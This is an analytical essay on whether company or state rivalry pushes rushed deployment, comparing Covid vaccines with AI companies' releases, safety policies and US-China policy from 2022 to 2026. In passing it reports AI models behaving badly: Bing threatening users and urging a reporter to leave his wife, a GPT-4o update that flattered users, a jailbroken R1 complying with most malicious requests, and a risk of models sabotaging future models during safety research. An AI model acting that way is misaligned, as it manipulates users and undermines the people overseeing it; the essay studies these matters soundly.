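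Russia had both a state's motives and a regulator inside the ministry that was developing the vaccine, while Pfizer had neither, so comparing them cannot show which factor mattered more. Other cases help separate the two. CanSino was a commercial company, yet its vaccine went into use early because the army could approve it. Britain and the United States had national pride at stake, but they left the decision to established regulators and waited. Russia also pressed for approval of Sputnik V in Europe, where the vaccine and the government behind it were the same and only the regulator was different. The European regulator was still asking for data in September 2021 (The Moscow Times, 2021).

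An independent regulator therefore probably accounts for most of the difference. But the source of the pressure affects whether a regulator can stay independent. Pfizer could not order the FDA to approve its vaccine, whereas the Russian government could approve its own. The White House had partial control, since it could delay the FDA's guidelines but failed to stop officials from publishing them. Its attempt to stop them is this case's clearest evidence for the brakes test, and it suggests that the pressure came from an election rather than a rival company or state.

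The timing of Sputnik V's efficacy claim suggests that a state programme was responding to a company. On 11 November, two days after Pfizer's announcement, the vaccine's developers claimed that it was 92 per cent effective, based on only 20 cases. The trial had three vaccinated people for each person in the placebo group, so the claim implies about four cases among the vaccinated and 16 in the placebo group. If two of those 16 cases had occurred among the vaccinated instead, the figure would have fallen to about 86 per cent. However, the developers say they had added early analyses to their plan on 5 November, four days before Pfizer's announcement.

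No competitor dropped out early enough to test whether the rush would have continued without it. But Russia had already won the race to announce an approval in August when it registered two more vaccines, EpiVacCorona and CoviVac, after limited trials. Vlassov notes that their developers published no safety or efficacy results for a long time. Being first cannot have been the reason for approving those two early. The reason may have been the epidemic, or the health ministry may have been used to approving vaccines without a large trial.

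## The race between AI companies since 2022

An American AI company can release a new model without a regulator's approval, whereas Pfizer needed the FDA's authorization to sell its vaccine. The company that wants to sell the model also decides when it is safe enough. If market competition makes companies hurry, the effects should be easy to see in this industry.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI expressed concern that the last stage of work on AGI might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. The project could belong to a company or a government. But OpenAI judges for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it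 has never announced that one does.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. According to Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written by campaigners against its later restructuring, its founders believed that the public would suffer if a profit-seeking business developed AGI. They saw Google as a rival before OpenAI had anything to sell. In an email to Elon Musk that year, later made public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that if people were going to develop AI anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first".

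### From ChatGPT to Bard

Journalists have documented the events of late 2022 and early 2023 unusually well, though today's models can do far more than the chatbots of that period.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had already trained a stronger model, GPT-4, and had been preparing to release that instead. The New York Times later reported that in mid-November executives told staff to release a chatbot quickly, using an older model. They wanted user feedback, and some of them feared that another company would release a chatbot first. No competitor had just launched one, so a timing test based only on whether a release followed a rival's would miss this competitive pressure.

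Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but mostly kept it from the public. In December 2022, its managers told staff that Google had to be more careful than a start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation. That same month, according to the New York Times, they declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. By January, they planned to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept and had set up a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of whether AI products are fair and ethical.

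On 6 February 2023 Google announced a chatbot named Bard. The next day Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, presented a new version of its Bing search engine built on GPT-4. An advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. After reporters noticed, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors may have been reacting to the error or to the impression that Google had fallen behind.

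Bing had worse problems. In long conversations it insulted and threatened users, and it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. The company had some warning before the launch, because a user had complained on its support forum in November about a test version's behaviour. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to review such releases, but Microsoft acknowledged in 2024 that it had run small tests with an early GPT-4 before the board reviewed them.

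Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that one employee had called Bard "a pathological liar" in internal tests, and that a senior manager had overruled her own team's assessment that it was not ready. Google answered that a group of senior leaders had approved a limited experiment with extra safeguards.

Executives spoke openly about the rivals they wanted to beat. In an interview on the day of the Bing launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Sam Schillace, a Microsoft manager, told colleagues in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry about things they could fix later, because the first company to release a product often wins in the long run. The email is better evidence than the interview because Schillace was not trying to impress the public. Google's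 chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2024 that companies go wrong when they play to "someone else's dance music", although by then Google had reorganised its AI work and released several models.

The harm these launches caused was mostly embarrassment, so they are better evidence of how companies behave under pressure than of how dangerous the results can be.

GPT-4 got much more testing. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. OpenAI also asked forecasters how its choices might affect the race between developers. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would slow the race. OpenAI decided not to wait, and published the prediction when it released the model.

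### Shorter tests

OpenAI announced its next major model, GPT-4o, on 13 May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into one week and planned the launch party before it knew the results. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to launch ahead of Google, and safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to check their findings. A later analysis reportedly found that the model was more persuasive than OpenAI's own standards allowed. OpenAI told the Post that it "didn't cut corners" but conceded that the launch had been stressful.

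Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on how to control future AI systems, resigned that same week. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model before release. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one of them said some dangerous abilities were found only after two months. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster and that it had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

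OpenAI may be partly right, because a computer can run thousands of test questions in a few hours. But automated tests mostly check for dangers that somebody has already thought of, and presumably nobody had thought of the abilities that took two months to find in GPT-4. A stronger model should also need more open-ended testing. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much the company missed, and most of the people who complained were anonymous.

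Google also made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 some weeks before publishing the model's safety report. It had called the model experimental, although anyone could use it.

Sometimes the commercial pressure came from users rather than a particular rival. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter people and agree with them too readily. Some expert testers had thought the new version seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials liked it. The company withdrew the update within days.

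### When a company may lower its own standards

Several AI companies have published policies stating what protections they will have in place before they build or release a dangerous model. Most of these policies include an exception that depends on what other developers do.

| Policy | Condition | Kind of rival |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | "a clearly bad actor (such as a rogue state)" is about to cause a catastrophe | Any, with a state as the example |
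| Anthropic, 2024 | "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" reaches a dangerous level of ability without equivalent safeguards | Any developer |
| OpenAI, 2025 | "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards" | Any developer |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic does not have a "significant lead" | Competing developers |

On 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI added its clause allowing it to lower its safety requirements in response to another developer. Before using the clause, OpenAI promises to confirm that the risks have actually changed, announce the decision publicly, and check that lower requirements would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to stay more protective than the developer it is responding to. If every developer had a clause like this and kept to it, none could be the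 first to lower its requirements, but one careless company would be enough to start the others lowering theirs.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, went further. In February 2026 it dropped a 2023 promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a list of complaints in which Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, says the new policy abandons any commitment to slow or stop alone. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

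In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. Anthropic's new condition follows the same logic, since the company would hold back only while it was far ahead. But leading companies are rarely far ahead, so the promise will seldom apply when the race is close and the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

In 2023 Anthropic imagined loosening its rules to stop a rogue state. By 2026, having a competitor close behind was enough reason to loosen them. Both "competitor" and "another frontier AI developer" can include a Chinese company, so these clauses do not rule out state rivalry as a motive. But they show that the companies expected pressure from any developer with a comparable model, whether or not a government was involved.

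### What a new model is worth

Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was $16.96 billion, according to company filings cited in Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Quarterly growth slowed to 47 per cent, after revenue had more than doubled between the first and second quarters.

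Anthropic's sales can change quickly. In the first half of 2026, 83 per cent of its revenue came from customers who pay for what they use instead of a regular subscription, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). The article also cites the analyst Henry Blodget's calculation that Anthropic's revenue grew by 88 per cent in February and 4 per cent in September. Summer holidays may explain part of the slowdown.

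Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* and Azhar's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* both report that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old. Many customers move from an old Claude model to a new one because it is better value, and would keep using the old one if they had to, so Anthropic would not necessarily lose four-fifths of its revenue if it skipped a release. The main danger is that a competitor releases a better model in the meantime, because customers who pay by use can switch without waiting for a contract to end.

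The leading AI company usually has a close competitor. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but warned that its lead "could be fleeting". By October, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) judged that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI over the summer, when customers disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The lead had changed hands before. Three years after Google's "code red" over ChatGPT, Altman declared one at OpenAI because of Google's Gemini 3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks.

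Prices are falling. According to Yeni Şafak, OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20 per cent in September. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download trail the best private ones by only about four months. A company that falls four months behind may therefore have to compete with models that are nearly free.

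Spending on computers makes it harder for AI companies to slow down. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than the year before, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, Rijo reports. That is about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.96 billion a quarter. The payments stretch over roughly two decades, and Anthropic may be able to cancel some of the contracts, but it owes much of the money whether or not customers like its next model. NASA had a similar problem with the Shuttle, whose fixed costs made every missed flight expensive.

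Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, for a total of about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The company had warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures might let less cautious competitors improve their models faster, according to Yeni Şafak. A prospectus has to disclose significant risks, even ones that may never happen, so the warning does not prove that Anthropic has lost customers because of its safety measures, only that its lawyers thought it could.

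### Using a model before selling it

AI companies now use their own models to build the next ones. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. This creates pressure to use a model inside the company as soon as possible, even if the company never releases it to customers.

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and A's new model would double the speed of its research. If A uses the model at once, then over the next three months it does research that would have taken six months at the old pace, while B does three months' worth. B then gets a similar model and doubles its speed too. A's lead has grown from three months' worth of work at the old pace to six, which B will need three months to cover at the new pace.

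Now suppose that A first spends those three months testing the model. Both companies do three months' work, so A's lead stays at three months' worth. B then starts using its own model without testing it, and at the doubled pace it needs only six weeks to cover the gap. Three months of testing have cost A half its lead. (These are invented numbers, and real research also depends on computers and experiments that a model cannot speed up as much.)

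A company loses sales when it delays a model's public launch, but delaying internal use also slows everything the company builds afterwards. Outsiders have less chance to object to internal use because they may not know the model exists, which also makes the timing test harder to apply.

Anthropic warned investors that its models increasingly do its research, "including our safety research", and that one that misbehaved could introduce weaknesses into future models, according to passages quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company also warned that its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports.

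If Anthropic's estimate is right, the risk is already real. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress. On 2 November 2026 the company said it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and eight days later it said it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before announcing that it had met the threshold, Anthropic had said that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably did not meet it by itself. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

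Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI, though the company does not put it that way. If his summary is accurate, Anthropic sees rapid internal use of its models as necessary to stay in business, and any rival that thinks the same has a reason to use its own models before it finishes testing them.

### Reasons to hold back

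Companies have also waited when they could have released a model. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back until March 2023, partly to avoid starting a race. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, praised that choice and contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Anthropic's restraint did not prevent the race, since OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway. In 2026 several companies paused training or shelved releases.

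Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has listed choices that he says cost the company money. Mowshowitz reports that they include delaying its Mythos model, strictly filtering questions about biology, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive but suspects that Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons.

Some customers reward caution. Axios attributes Anthropic's position in June largely to its early focus on businesses, and a business that lets an AI model write its software has good reason to want one that does not invent facts or delete files. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, agrees that companies can profit from safety if the market demands it, but expects fierce competition to distort their judgement. But customers mostly pay for protection against harm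 to themselves. They have less reason to pay for tests of whether a model could help a stranger make a biological weapon, and Dafoe expects competitors to drop such precautions.

Competition for staff may do more to spread responsible practices. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He calls this a race to the top. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic, by staying at the front, also encourages rivals to build dangerous systems sooner. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

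The founders also give reasons for racing other than profit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he began as a biologist looking for treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and moved into AI to speed up that work. He also cites rivalry between states as a reason not to stop, writing in a passage quoted by WPXI that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

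A company with such motives still has to compete in the market. OpenAI said in its charter that influencing AGI would require substantial resources and a place at the cutting edge of the technology. Companies have since raised most of those resources from investors and customers, so even a founder who does not care about money has to attract them. Calvin's list attributes the remark "you can't do safety from second place" to Anthropic. A founder who believes this and trusts no other company to be careful will mind losing very much. In the race models this is high enmity, which makes the race more dangerous even if no competitor is greedy.

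Both companies have legal structures meant to protect them from such pressure. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware required its directors to consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026). However, Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filings. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake generally chooses a majority of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

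### Which rivals the companies were watching

By the timing test, most of these decisions appear to be responses to other companies. Google declared a code red within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI declared one within weeks of Gemini 3's. With so many companies releasing products, a launch that follows a rival's is weak evidence of a response, but a launch the day before a rival's announced event is stronger evidence. If competitors held 12 such events a year, a date picked at random would fall on the day before one of them only about 3 per cent of the time (12 divided by 365). Bard's announcement and GPT-4o's launch both came the day before a rival's event, and executives reportedly chose GPT-4o's date for that reason.

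In October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. But the reports on OpenAI's decision describe fear of rival chatbots, and Schillace and Nadella wrote and talked about the market.

No leading company has dropped out, so the removal test can't be applied in its usual form. Google's case is close to the reverse, because a competitor appeared. Google had a working chatbot for more than a year but held it back. It then announced one about ten weeks after a competitor launched ChatGPT, and opened it to the public the next month. Google's technology had not changed much in that time, and neither had the rivalry between the United States and China. Competition was not the only thing that changed, since ChatGPT also showed Google that the public wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes. Even so, this is some of the best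 evidence in any of these cases that a commercial rival caused the rush.

Amodei's estimates may explain why American competitors matter most from day to day. He estimates, according to WPXI, that the gap between one American company and the next is seldom more than a few months, while their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to twelve. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead over another American company, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. The difference shrinks if Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are closer than he thinks. If the lead were four months, as Epoch estimates for downloadable models, many of them Chinese, the same delay would use up more than a third of it.

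The brakes test gives a less complete answer. When the companies weakened their own promises, they mostly cited other developers. They could have tried to agree on a common minimum, but Felstead argues that fear of competition law deters them, since regulators may treat an agreement to hold back products as a cartel. In 2024, Anthropic asked the American government to explain what kinds of cooperation on safety it would allow. A law binding all the companies would avoid the problem, but their release decisions cannot show whether they lack one because of their own lobbying or because of their government's rivalry with China.

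## Rivalry between the United States and China over AI

American AI companies have mostly chosen release dates by watching one another. If rivalry with China has made them deploy earlier or with less care, it has probably done so through the American government, which can scrap a safety rule, decline to make one, or buy the companies' products. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump both made important decisions about AI in the name of beating China, but not all of those decisions affected deployment in the same way.

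### The chip controls

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials acted partly because they believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an irreversible advantage. The controls were meant to slow China's progress in AI. They did not remove any American safety rule or give any American company a reason to release a model early.

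US export controls on chips seem to have held back Chinese AI companies. A speaker at a debate covered by IT Brief UK quoted the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, as saying that its problem had never been money but the chip bans. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans in which Huawei produces only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Phenomenal World (2025) argues that the controls are at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. The controls could have done both, since engineers who are short of chips have more reason to use them efficiently. The net effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe the models that Chinese companies would have built with all the chips they wanted.

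In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, the front-runner's safety cannot exceed its lead divided by its rival's enmity, so slowing the rival should let the front-runner be more careful. If the front-runner has two rivals, the limit is the smaller of the two ratios.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company leads a Chinese rival by 0.3 and that the rival's enmity is 1. Dividing the lead by the enmity gives the safety level this allows, 0.3. The company also leads an American competitor by 0.1, and that competitor's enmity is 0.25, which allows 0.4. The Chinese rival sets the limit, even though it is further behind, because it minds losing more. If chip controls double the lead over China to 0.6, the company's safety can rise only to 0.4, because the American competitor then sets the limit. Slowing China further would not improve safety unless something also restrained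 the American companies.

### DeepSeek and the repeal of Biden's order

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public model, and anyone could download it. Trump took office the same day and revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order had required companies to share safety test results with the government before releasing models above a certain level of ability, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). It was a weak safeguard because officials could read the results but could not stop a release.

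David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said R1 showed that "the race was very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But Trump had promised during his election campaign, before R1 existed, to undo Biden's rules, so the model gave his supporters a better argument for a decision he had already made.

R1 did make at least one company hurry. A week after its release, when DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, Sam Altman welcomed the new competitor and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". He might have responded to Google in much the same way. A Chinese company can be an ordinary commercial rival, so counting every reaction to a Chinese model as state rivalry exaggerates the role of governments.

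R1 also gives reason to doubt that releasing models quickly helps a country stay ahead. It appeared four months after OpenAI's o1, the first model of its kind. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, point out that OpenAI revealed little about how o1 worked, but its release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing. They argue that the leader's progress helps its rivals advance, because AI methods spread through published papers, staff who change jobs, and the training of new models on the output of old ones. They acknowledge that countries have kept a lead for decades in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, where the knowledge is harder to copy.

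### Removing checks at home

The White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. It opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, which it compared to the space race. According to Transformer, the plan called for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, and speeding up government purchases of AI, especially by the Defense Department. The purchases could speed up deployment directly. The rest of the plan was more about preventing future constraints, since the main federal one had ended in January.

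The plan also changed what winning meant. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and Sacks said America would win when the world ran on American technology. By that measure, selling chips to China might even help, because Chinese companies would keep depending on them. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips in China. A government that believed the first country with AGI would dominate the rest would have had little reason to allow these sales, but Nvidia stood to make money from them.

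That same month, Trump signed an order to sustain America's AI dominance through a "minimally burdensome" national policy, according to Mondaq's *White House Releases National Legislative Policy Framework for AI*. The resulting framework, published in March 2026, asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* quotes its demand that state laws not act contrary to the "national strategy to achieve global AI dominance". States could still enforce laws against fraud and protect children and consumers. The framework also told Congress not to create a new federal AI regulator.

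So the framework was an attempt to remove one set of restrictions without replacing them. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains that the framework was only a list of recommendations and had no legal force by itself. State legislators had introduced about 370 AI measures by June 2026, nearly a third of them in chambers led by Trump's own party.

### The order that Trump postponed

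In the spring of 2026, the administration considered letting federal agencies examine the most powerful models before release. It was reacting to Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. In April, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the head of the central bank called bank executives to an urgent meeting about the model, according to the Associated Press article *Trump Pulls Back AI Order over Fears It Could Slow US Technology*.

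Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed it hours before the ceremony. He said that America was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*). *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg put pressure on him the night before. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that build AI models. Trump may have been sincerely worried about China, but he changed his mind after hearing from people with a commercial interest in the decision.

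He signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, and the signed version allows up to 30. According to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), some in the industry had wanted 14. Participation is voluntary in both versions, and the signed text rules out any mandatory licence. Fortune (2026) places the 30 days before public release, but under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, they come before a company gives the model to "other trusted partners", so the public might have to wait longer.

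This order was a weaker restraint than the one proposed, but slightly stronger than what the government had on 1 June. It shows that concern for national security can lead a government to check models as well as to rush them. Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, decides which models are dangerous enough to examine.

The review would have taken away little of the lead that Trump wanted to protect. If American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, as Dario Amodei estimates, a 30-day wait equals about 8 to 17 per cent of the lead. A 90-day wait would be much more serious, at 25 to 50 per cent. But these figures overstate the loss, because a company could continue to use the model internally and train the next one while it waits.

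In January 2025 Sacks argued against Biden's rules because China was close behind, and in May 2026 Trump argued against a review because America was ahead. If both a narrow lead and a comfortable one count as reasons to avoid safety checks, the size of the lead is probably not the deciding factor.

### Pressure from the military

The armed forces can speed up deployment more directly because they choose which systems they use. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, has said that "speed wins" in military AI and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, quotes a proposal that the military deploy new models "within 30 days of public release". Military testers would then have up to 30 days to examine a model after its release,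 about as long as the June order gives officials to examine one beforehand.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. Trump responded in February 2026 by ordering all federal agencies to stop using Claude, and the company was still fighting the government in court in May, the Associated Press reported. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

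This is clear evidence of a government pressing a company to loosen its restrictions, but the pressure concerned how the military could use an existing model, not whether Anthropic should release one sooner. The government also relied on market competition, since it could threaten to take its business to a competitor. It could not have threatened a single state laboratory this way, but the laboratory's staff could hardly have refused an order.

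### Whether China is racing for the same thing

AI policy researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China is not racing to AGI. They see no sign of a large state project like the one that built the atomic bomb. In their view, the race is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

China's published plans give little sign of a crash programme to build AGI. The AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention AGI and concentrates on getting AI into industry, partly because the population is ageing. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer adds that Beijing has not tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, as a state project to build AGI would probably require.

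China's published plans don't show conclusively whether it is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, because a government can keep a weapons programme secret. The heads of the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. China can also compete hard over AI without trying to build AGI first. Anthropic reports that Chinese strategists hope AI will help their armed forces overtake America's, and that the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

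American officials have overestimated a rival's commitment before, as with Germany's atomic bomb program. The Moon race is perhaps the more worrying precedent, since Soviet leaders committed to a landing only after Kennedy had announced an American one. A country that believes it is in a race can draw its rival into one. Arbel and Tokson fear the same could happen with AI, because each side may see the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes this process as already under way, with American technology controls and China's responses making each other harsher.

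### A price war with a regulator

Chinese AI companies compete with one another on price. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered a model for one yuan (about 14 American cents) per million input tokens, which are words or parts of words. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, undercut it within days. Alibaba then cut the price of one model by 97 per cent, and Baidu made two of its models free on the same day. These companies were plainly responding to one another, much as General Electric and Westinghouse had when they sold reactors at a loss.

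Chinese AI companies face a regulatory delay that American companies do not. Since August 2023, companies have had to submit a security assessment and register with China's internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the public there. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, but did not open it to everyone until 31 August, once it had approval. A technical standard from 2024 also requires companies to test their models with long lists of questions, and a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it should not answer.

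Rivalry with another great power does not force a government to abandon approval before release. The delay harms China less than it might seem to. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, so Baidu lost few Chinese users to American companies while it waited for approval. The rule also delayed Baidu's domestic competitors, much as certification delays all airliner manufacturers.

But the Chinese checks are mainly about political content. They do not cover models that companies use only internally, and they seem to do little about some of the dangers safety researchers worry about. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models they tested. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results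 as of 2025.

The two arguments from China's example are also in tension. If Beijing is not trying to reach AGI first, its willingness to delay chatbots is weaker evidence of what a government would do if it thought a few months could decide the race.

### The companies' use of the race

Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors go further in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), arguing that American technology companies promoted the story of a race with China to win contracts and avoid regulation. Transformer bases much of its account on this paper.

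Technology companies were citing competition with China before the current AI boom. In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. The next year Mark Zuckerberg warned senators, who were questioning him about a privacy scandal, that restricting facial recognition could leave America behind China. Scale AI, which supplies data for training models, pressed the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and won a $249 million military contract in 2022.

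In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. When the White House invited proposals for its Action Plan, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked China to support every proposal, even one to let AI companies train models on copyrighted work. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI firms because it wins them state support.

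This shows that companies used the argument, but not that it was decisive. When the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models and did not say that it would help China. The companies' argument could also be correct even though it serves their interests.

The companies disagree about China policy. Nvidia wants to sell chips there and says that America wins by sharing its technology, while Anthropic wants tighter export controls. Each says that its policy would help America beat China, and each would gain commercially from it. Their disagreement makes it unlikely that they jointly invented the rivalry, but their shared argument suggests that they know how well it persuades officials in Washington. It persuades them because many already fear China, so commercial lobbying and state rivalry can together weaken restraints on deploying unsafe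 technology.

### The case that the danger is real

Anthropic agrees that competition with China could make AI less safe, but it wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months rather than stop racing. It argues that if Chinese developers catch up, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without proper checks, and governments will be reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. To secure that lead, it proposes restricting China's access to chips and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the output of American ones. It also expects China to be more willing to discuss safety if the United States is well ahead.

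In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a coalition of democracies should develop AI quickly while denying their rivals the chips to keep up, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they stopped opposing it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that same year in *Situational Awareness* that the survival of the free world was at stake. He also thought that a healthy lead would give America time to make AI safe. He later started an investment fund that mostly buys shares in companies supplying energy, chips and data centres, and it has grown to more than $1.5 billion. He would therefore profit from the expansion he recommends, although he may well have invested because he believed his forecast.

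The strongest part of this case is that the United States can slow China without skipping any safety work. Export controls can extend the American lead even if every American model undergoes months of testing. The weakness is that a lead improves safety only if someone uses the extra time for safety work. American companies compete mainly with one another, and a company will not use the time that way on its own unless it is far ahead of the others. In May 2026, the government treated a safety review as a threat to the American lead.

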